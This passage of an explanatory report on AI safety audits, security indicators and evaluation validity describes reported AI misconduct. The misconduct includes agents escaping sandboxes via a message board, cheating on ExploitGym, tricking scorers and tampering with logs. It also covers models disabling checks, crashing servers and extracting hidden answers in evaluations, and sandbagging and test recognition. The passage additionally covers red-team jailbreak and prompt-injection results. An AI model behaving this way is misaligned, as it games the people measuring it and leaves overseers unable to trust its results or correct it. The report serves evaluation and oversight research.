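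The critics object especially to the rules on interviews. In comments to NPR, relayed in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before they talk to anyone else. They also can't read internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a concern informally. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, argues that the program treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks.

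OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI for a statement about anything they learn informally.

The request procedure addresses only part of the complaint. An employee who knows about an ignored warning may not want management to learn that an assessor has asked for an interview, particularly after the dismissals. Even if that employee spoke to Apollo, it would still need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof before publishing the information. This rule is sensible because one employee's recollection may be wrong. Apollo can also say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

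Raila's point about standards is fair but doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than those Anthropic announced a month earlier. But OpenAI admitted four organisations at once, each with a different speciality, which comes closer to the AI Evaluator Forum's call for several evaluators at each developer. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in a follow-up in early 2027, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

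### The Hugging Face investigation

The assessors who investigated the July 2026 break-in had limited time and a great deal of material. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices, which took six days in total. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later extended the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

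If all three were there every day, they spent 18 person-days on site. METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic took more than seven times as much labour. OpenAI also set the scope. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the period as 7 to 13 July, but the web version by Wijk and colleagues lists dates from 26 June. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents' activity had gone on for about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

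Even so, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating that worked throughout ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The report quotes the agents' own messages and reasoning, which makes these findings much stronger than a reconstruction from the damage at Hugging Face would have been. Wijk and colleagues also state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI made none that were important to their conclusions.

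The analysis was the weak point. The investigators had so much text to read that they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They relied heavily on AI agents instead, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the break-in. The agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk called the tool "very credulous" because it often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to examine. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

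Because of these faults, the report is good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence that they did nothing else. When the tool reported an attempt to tamper with a log, a person could check the transcript, but it was much harder to find what the tool had missed. Even if a random sample of 300 messages marked as harmless contained no errors, about 1 per cent of all the messages marked that way could still be wrong, as with the 300 planted documents in the mail assistant's test. In a collection of 50,000, that would be 500 messages, any of which might describe another attack.

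The investigators set out to understand the agents' behaviour. Tracing it to particular training runs would have been a separate, longer job. In July METR listed what a fuller investigation should cover. According to the news site The Decoder, its questions include whether training rewarded the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months.

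Investigators would depend on AI tools even if they had more time, and Greenblatt expects future investigations to be harder. He had no strong reason to believe that the agents helping him would sabotage the work, but he thinks this will probably change. Investigators who distrusted their tools would have to check much more of the material themselves and would need far longer than six days on site.

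## Security indicators and what they measure

An assessor with good access still has to decide what to measure. An indicator needs a rule for interpreting the evidence. For example, "the model refused 290 of 300 dangerous requests, and the pass mark is 285" is an indicator, provided the assessor also says which requests count as dangerous and what counts as a refusal. "The model resists misuse" isn't an indicator because it has no such rule, so two assessors could see the same results and disagree about whether the model passed.

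Most security indicators belong to one of three families.

| Family | What it measures | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | How often something goes wrong | Successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Tasks completed ÷ tasks set, or number of steps completed |
| Controls | Whether a safeguard exists and works | Safeguards in place ÷ safeguards required; attacks stopped ÷ attacks the safeguard should stop |

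A good score in one family of indicators is weak evidence of a good score in the others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, but had mixed results on safeguards and security. CAISI was right to report the two separately, because capability affects how much harm a failed safeguard does. For example, two models might each answer 5 per cent of dangerous requests. If 10 per cent of the weaker model's answers are useful and 80 per cent of the stronger model's are, the weaker model gives useful help with 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests and the stronger with 4 per cent.

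### Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, has one of the most detailed sets of outcome indicators. It applies to generative AI services for the public. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full list of 31 risks that the tests cover:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion, promotion of terrorism and pornography
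- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

An answer qualifies if it contains none of these risks. The standard requires at least 90 per cent of a model's answers to qualify, and an appendix describes how to test this.

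| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers qualify |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People mark one sample of the general answers and software marks another, and each sample must score at least 90 per cent. Only this rule is a requirement in the body of the standard. The bank sizes and the two refusal limits are in the appendix, which is for reference.

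The two refusal tests complement each other, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't solve its problems with political content by blocking all discussion of politics.

These indicators mostly measure whether the model produces forbidden content. The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although broad entries such as endangering national security might cover some of this help. The standard requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks and to check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but it sets no maximum success rate for either.

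AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a different scoring rule. It tests responses in 12 categories of hazard and compares the share that break its rules with the share from a reference system built from openly available models. The grades are:

- Excellent: less than 0.1 per cent of responses break the rules.
- Very Good: less than half the reference system's rate.
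- Good: between half and one and a half times that rate.
- Fair: more than one and a half times that rate.
- Poor: more than three times that rate.

If the reference system broke the rules in 2 per cent of its responses, a model with a rate of 2.9 per cent would be graded Good. A safer reference system could lower the model's grade even though the model had not changed.

AILuminate's top grade allows 0.1 per cent of answers to be bad and the Chinese standard allows 10 per cent, but the two percentages are not comparable because the questions and the definitions of a bad answer differ. CAICT, the Chinese state-linked institute that tests models, acknowledges in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) that the industry hasn't agreed on test methods, data sets or indicators, and that results from different testers are hard to compare. Guidance from two Chinese government departments,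 reported by Xinhua in May 2026, aims to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable".

### Resistance to repeated attacks

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a success rate based on one attempt per test case can make a system look safer than it is. Some tests of prompt injection therefore measure the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

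Anthropic published figures of this kind for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, from a benchmark of strong attacks that the security company Gray Swan developed and ran. About 5 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, about a third within ten attempts, and about 63 per cent within 100. Describing the model as "95 per cent resistant" would therefore have been accurate only for an attacker limited to one attempt.

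If every attempt had the same independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one in a series of 100 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The lower result suggests that some cases were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt. A developer could learn more from studying how these cases differ than from the average success rate.

### What a perfect score allows

A system that passes all 1,000 tests may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be that high. When there are no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

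For a service with ten million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent means 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the assessor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The figure of 30,000 assumes that the tests resemble ordinary requests. If the assessor tested only attacks, the limit applies only to attacks. With one attack in every 10,000 requests, the service would face 1,000 attacks a day, and up to three would succeed. Even one success could be serious if it emptied a company's mailbox.

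Whether the tests are independent matters just as much. Suppose the 1,000 tests were 50 rewordings each of 20 basic attacks, and the model always treated the rewordings of an attack alike. The assessor would have only 20 independent results, and the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

Chance also affects whether a model passes. A model whose true rate of qualifying answers was 89 per cent would fall short of the Chinese requirement, but would still reach 900 out of 1,000 about one time in six. If its developer could run the test three times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance of passing would rise to more than 40 per cent. An assessor should therefore report how many times it ran a test, including the runs the model failed.

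### The UK institute's network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated attack on a company's network to measure how well a model can carry out such attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute can count how many steps a model completes, or how often it completes all 32.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer model version later finished it in 6 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to measure either rate well.

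| Result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap between 26 and 65 per cent, so both models could have had the same true success rate. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so a direct comparison is clearer. If the models were equally good and produced nine successes between them, chance would create a gap of at least three successes about 37 per cent of the time.

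The newer model may well be better, and other tests might show it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each model, which would be expensive because each attempt is long. Counting completed steps gets more information from each attempt, although a model could complete many easy steps and always stop at the same hard one.

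Long attacks also make small improvements look dramatic. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30 per cent chance of finishing would require a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and a 60 per cent chance would require 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. This is partly an effect of the scoring rule, but it also matters in practice because a real attacker often needs every step to work.

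For some decisions, the difference between 30 and 60 per cent hardly matters. If a company wants to know whether a model can carry out the simulated attack at all, one genuine success is enough to show that it can.

### Controls on weights and systems

Success rates are much less useful for the theft of model weights. Nobody can arrange 1,000 independent attempts by a foreign intelligence service and count how many succeed. RAND, a US research institute, instead defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer's protections could probably stop:

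- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
- Level 5: those organisations' top-priority operations.

An assessor checks which protections the developer has, such as limits on who can copy the weights, and tries to get past some of them. The resulting level is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It is more useful than a claim of "strong security", which could mean anything from stopping amateurs to stopping a state, because it specifies the kind of attacker the protections should stop. Level 3, for example, doesn't include protection against a determined intelligence service.

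A thief needs only one way in, so an assessor can't sensibly average the scores for a developer's defences. Excellent encryption would not make up for an engineer's laptop from which anyone could copy the model's weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, covers a much wider range of controls in its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, including access management, data protection and model security. A company can use it as a checklist, and a customer can use it to compare suppliers. The simplest indicator is the share of applicable objectives that the company meets.

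This share can be misleading because the objectives differ in importance. A company that met 240 of the 243 would score almost 99 per cent, but the three it missed might be the ones that prevent outsiders from accessing its model weights. The assessor should name the unmet objectives as well as count them.

A control may also exist without working. A checklist would record that the mail assistant had a filter, even though the filter never read spreadsheet comments. An assessor needs one indicator for whether the filter exists and another for the share of attacks it stops, preferably for each type of file. Checking that the filter exists takes minutes, but measuring how many attacks it stops may take weeks, so a hurried assessor has a reason to report only the first indicator. ISO certification of a management system has a similar limit.

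### What CAICT tested

CAICT combines several kinds of indicator. In July 2025 it published security evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two of DeepSeek's. The tests assessed the models' security in writing code, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. CAICT gave one model its best rating, "controllable risk", and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

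CAICT describes a test set of more than 15,000 items for coding models. Its testers took code from real open-source projects and used 13 attack methods to turn it into malicious instructions. The items cover nine programming languages and 14 common coding tasks.

The ratings are less useful to buyers because CAICT published most of its detailed results without naming the models. A buyer can learn that two of the 15 models were high-risk but may not be able to find out which two. The 15 models also came from only three companies, so the ratings don't show what proportion of Chinese models are high-risk.

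CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200 per cent rise in harmful output when testers tried to induce it. This means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, which a check of final answers alone could have missed.

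For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI lists five categories, with examples of the tests in each:

- the internal security of AI, including another test of coding models
- AI platforms, including whether the platforms used to develop large models are trustworthy
- AI applications, including smartphones with AI functions
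- AI used for security work, including agents that automate security tasks
- AI infrastructure, including how much coding AI does autonomously.

The coding-autonomy test seems to measure a capability, while the platform test probably depends more on controls. A company could therefore hold a CAICT certificate that doesn't show how often attacks on its model succeed. Registration is voluntary, so companies with weak products may not register.

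CAICT also began separate tests in April 2026 of agent "skills", the packaged functions through which an AI agent uses outside tools, data and services. An industry bulletin reported that the tests have 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, covering whether skills work reliably, stay under control and comply with the rules. With so many items, the overall result depends heavily on how they are combined.

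### Averages and worst cases

Of the 24 attacks that fooled the mail assistant, 21 used spreadsheet comments. If 40 of the 400 attacks in that test had used such comments, the success rate would be 53 per cent for those attacks and less than 1 per cent for the rest, although the average would still be 6 per cent. An attacker who discovered that spreadsheet comments worked so often would use them every time, so the 53 per cent would be a much better guide to the danger than the average.

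The Chinese standard could miss a similar weakness. It calls for at least 50 of the 2,000 general questions to cover each of the first 17 risks, including the promotion of terrorism. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions about terrorism but acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5 per cent. If it also answered 20 questions about terrorism among the 500 it should refuse, but refused the other 480, its refusal rate would be 96 per cent. The model would be expected to pass both tests.

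Veracode, which sells code-security tools, tests whether AI models write secure code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56 per cent across more than 100 models over four years. The best of the 11 models in the latest round reached 68 per cent. Models still performed worst in Java, despite clear improvement, so a bank that writes most of its software in Java should pay more attention to the Java result than to the overall average.

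Assessors can reduce this problem by publishing a result for each category and setting a minimum score for the most serious ones. But separate results need larger samples. A random sample of 1,000 questions from the Chinese bank might include only 25 about terrorism. Even if the model passed them all, its true failure rate on the subject could be as high as 11 per cent. To show a failure rate below about 1 per cent for each of the 31 risks, the assessor would need the model to pass all of roughly 300 questions per risk, or 9,300 in total.

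### When a pass mark becomes a training target

Once a pass mark is public, a developer has a reason to train its model to reach it. The Chinese standard encourages something close to this by suggesting that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. A January 2026 draft guide from the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee goes further, advising developers to keep tuning and retesting a model until it passes if it narrowly misses the required level of security, and to return to the design stage if it misses by a wide margin.

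This is sensible engineering if the developer tests the improved model on new questions, since testing is largely meant to help developers fix faults. It becomes a problem if the developer trains on the same questions that later decide whether the model passes, which the standard allows because it doesn't require the two question banks to be separate.

Suppose a model gives qualifying answers to 80 per cent of new questions. The developer trains it on 1,500 of the 2,000 questions in the test bank, and it then passes 99 per cent of those. The training also improves its answers to other questions slightly, so it passes 82 per cent of the remaining 500. Its overall score is almost 95 per cent, well above the pass mark, but users with new questions will still get unacceptable answers 18 per cent of the time.

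The standard suggests updating the question banks at least once a month, which helps if the new questions are substantially different and the developer hasn't seen them. MLCommons keeps some of AILuminate's prompts hidden for the same reason. A third-party assessor can keep questions hidden more credibly than a developer, since a developer that writes its own test has access to the answers. Later tests may still become less informative as developers learn what kinds of questions to expect.

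Some would conclude that simple pass marks do more harm than good. They can give customers false confidence, and developers may neglect dangers that don't affect the score. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the Chinese standard, so they had some influence over the pass marks they would have to meet. CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

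Abandoning pass marks would probably make things worse, because developers eager to release a product could then accept almost any result. A simple score is also easy to check. A small company can afford to run a 1,000-question test, and a regulator can repeat it without first settling any disagreement about the developer's overall approach to risk.

Simple pass marks are also good at catching bad products. A model whose true rate of qualifying answers was 80 per cent would have almost no chance of reaching 900 out of 1,000 on questions it had not seen. The test can therefore keep the worst models off the market at low cost, though it can't reliably separate 89 per cent from 90 or show that a model is safe enough for every use. Hidden questions and a separate minimum for the gravest risks would improve this screening, even if assessors could afford large samples for only a few of those risks.

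## Test methods and the validity of their results

A well-chosen indicator can still give a misleading result if the test doesn't suit the question. In the hypothetical hacking assessment described earlier, a model scored 12 per cent because it refused most of the tasks, although it could complete 60 per cent of them.

Reliability means that repeating a test gives similar results, and validity means that the results support the conclusion drawn from them. The 12 per cent figure may have been reliable, because the model might refuse the same tasks every time, but it was not a valid measure of what the model could do.

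*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, divides validity into construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept the evaluator has in mind, and external validity, which is whether its results hold in real conditions. A multiple-choice exam on computer security would have poor construct validity as a measure of hacking ability, because someone can know the answers and still be unable to break into a system. A test on undefended practice servers might measure hacking ability well but have poor external validity for a bank whose security staff would notice the attack.

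### The steps of an evaluation

A developer might claim that its new model could not break into a small company's network on its own. Evaluating this claim takes eight steps: stating the claim, describing the threat, choosing tasks, eliciting the model's ability, running the test, scoring it, reading the logs and interpreting the result.

The type of claim affects every later step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models. This developer's claim is about ability, so the assessor should test a version without safeguards and try to get the best performance out of it. If the developer had claimed that its product refuses to help with break-ins, the assessor would leave the safeguards on and attack them.

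The assessor describes the threat by specifying who might misuse the model, how skilled they are, what they can spend and what they want to attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members have not settled whether every evaluation needs such a description, since some evaluations don't measure risk. A security assessment does need one, because otherwise the assessor has no basis for deciding how long to let the model keep trying.

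The assessor then chooses tasks that resemble the threat, for example 200 tasks ranging from guessing a weak password to taking over a server. The international network recommends reading test items by hand and checking their difficulty. If every strong model scores 95 per cent, the test is "saturated" and can't be used to compare them. Results from people who tried the same tasks also help, because a model's score of 10 per cent could be poor or impressive depending on how well experts do.

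Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. The assessor should do this on different tasks from those that produce the final score, or it may tune the model to the quirks of the test. The network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Of the 200 tasks, the assessor might use 5, 145 and 50. Using separate tasks for the final test makes the score less biased but also less precise, since 25 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 64 per cent.

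A small first run is sensible because it can expose faults in the test before the assessor pays for a large one. The assessor also records the model version, the settings and the company that hosts the model. The same model can have different abilities on different hosts, for example because one host has compressed it to save money.

Scoring is easy when software can check for a definite result, such as a secret string of characters that the model could find only by breaking into a system. Evaluators often use another model to score open-ended answers. They should compare a sample of its scores with scores given by people.

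The assessor needs to check the logs to see how the model reached each result before returning to the developer's claim. An apparent failure may be a refusal or a formatting error, and an apparent success may be a trick. One genuine break-in would refute the claim for networks of that type. If the model never succeeded, the assessor could say only that it failed with this harness, budget and set of tasks. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, warns that readers need to recognise many findings as probabilities, not certainties.

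### What each method can show

The hacking test above uses agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Assessors have four other main methods.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | How models compare on many short tasks | Short tasks may differ greatly from real work | Writing and checking the tasks |
| Expert red teaming | That a weakness exists | Finding nothing proves little | Skilled people's time |
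| Agent tasks | Whether a model can complete a long job | The result depends on the harness and budget | Computing power and reading logs |
| Penetration test of the developer | Whether attackers can reach the weights or data | It covers only the routes the testers try | Specialists, and care to avoid disruption |
| Controlled trial with people | Whether a model makes its users more successful | The model may be out of date by the end | Months of work, participants and premises |

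Benchmarks are the easiest test method to repeat with every new model, so they suit screening. Red teaming is better at finding attacks that nobody wrote into a benchmark. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden cyber help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically over long exchanges. Simple prompts alone would not have shown how well the attack worked.

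In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into the developer's own systems under agreed rules. If they copy a dummy file from the server that holds the model's weights, they have shown that a thief could do the same. Failing to find a way in after three weeks is only weak evidence that a state agency would fail if it spent a year trying.

Outside assessors sometimes lack the resources to repeat a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be more dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to do the same, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead, and their recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try a helpful-only model on realistic biological scenarios and judge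 how much it would help a beginner. This method is fairly quick, but experts may misjudge where beginners get stuck.

### A trial with 153 people

The direct way to find out how much LLMs help beginners in biology is to watch beginners work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) observed 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, as they attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

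The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. They worked independently in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Full attendance would have come to almost 24,000 hours of work.

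Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, so the trial did not show that AI made no difference.

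Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the plausible range included no benefit.

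Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark would not have shown that beginners might struggle to get a correct answer from a model or to physically carry it out.

The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. The results are therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about later ones. Researchers could still use such trials to learn how well faster tests predict what people achieve, and then run the best of those tests on each new model.

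### Weak elicitation

A test can easily underestimate a model by giving it too little time or poor tools. When the AI Security Institute raised the token budget in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so that score was a lower limit on what the models could do.

The harness also affects test results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available. Without this feature, the model can lose track of what it has already found.

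To avoid underestimating the risk, assessors can use the strongest tools and the largest budget that a realistic attacker would have, and report both. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time and costs $200 per attempt would cost about $4,000 per success, which a criminal might pay to get into a company's bank account. Too large a budget can make an attack look more likely to succeed than it would be for the attackers the assessor is worried about.

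### Faulty and leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden automated tests. To build it, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

Many faults still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, a correct repair would fail one test unless the model created a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

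The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that the model often failed, but it amounts to 82 problems, more than 16 per cent of the whole test. If none of these could be passed honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so further gains would have been hard to interpret. The audit was also unlikely to find checks that accepted wrong answers, because it looked only at problems that the model often failed.

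Leaked answers also inflated scores. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. Each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen parts of the test in training, but not how many points that added to their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

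OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where leaks seemed rarer. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too, so moving to a new public benchmark is evidently not enough. Keeping tasks private prevents most leaks, but someone still has to check that each task is solvable and that its scoring accepts every correct answer. A third-party assessor that keeps its tasks secret loses the help of outsiders who might have found faults in them.

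### Cheating

A model can also get credit without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it actually works. In CAISI's logs, models searched the internet for published answers and disabled the checks that would have failed their code. In a test of whether models could exploit specific software flaws, some crashed the server instead, and the scorer counted this as a successful attack.

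Cheating of this last kind produced successful results in 4.8 per cent of the logs from that test. The rates in CAISI's other examples were between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. All these rates are lower limits because the reviewers may have missed cases.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating in cyber tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so the institute thinks the details of training matter as well as ability.

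Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their chain of thought. To detect cheating, the institute uses an automated monitor and people who read the transcripts. It believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it can't be certain.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving automated reviewers the intended solution so that they can flag successes achieved in another way. To remove opportunities to cheat, CAISI also now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it allows models to install software but visit only approved sites.

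Stricter rules can make a test less realistic. CAISI used to forbid models to look up any further information about a software flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. Its new rule allows models to do the same but still forbids them to look up published analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR encountered cheating in June 2026, when it tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from the model's success rate on software tasks of many lengths.

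METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final checks would look for. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

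| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts ten very long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The scoring choice therefore determines whether the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is below, equal to or above the length of these tasks.

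Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting these attempts as failures assumes that it would not have solved the tasks, but it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have completed. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them could make the model look too capable, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, which would leave mainly easier tasks in the results.

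For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The figure above 270 hours was far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The 11.3-hour figure depended on METR having recognised the cheating correctly, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR therefore did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement.

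METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement.

The three figures would still be good enough for some decisions. Even the lowest interval begins at five hours, so unless METR missed a lot of cheating, the model could probably complete four-hour software tasks at least half the time. The figures would not be good enough to apply a rule that required stronger protections at 40 hours, because METR's usual method would put the model below that limit and the other two would put it above.

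### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may hide a dangerous ability by underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging, or avoid misbehaviour that it would show outside the test.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it showed little sign of holding back. But in 52 per cent of these cases, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The rate in the comparison cases was zero, so the warning about high scores probably revealed the test.

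This makes the good result harder to interpret, since GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly only because it recognised the test. It also answered correctly when it showed no visible suspicion, which is somewhat reassuring. But the international network points out that a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, though realistic tests are expensive to build. They can also read the model's raw chain of thought and publish, beside the score, how often it shows the model suspecting a test. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces for this purpose since GPT-5.

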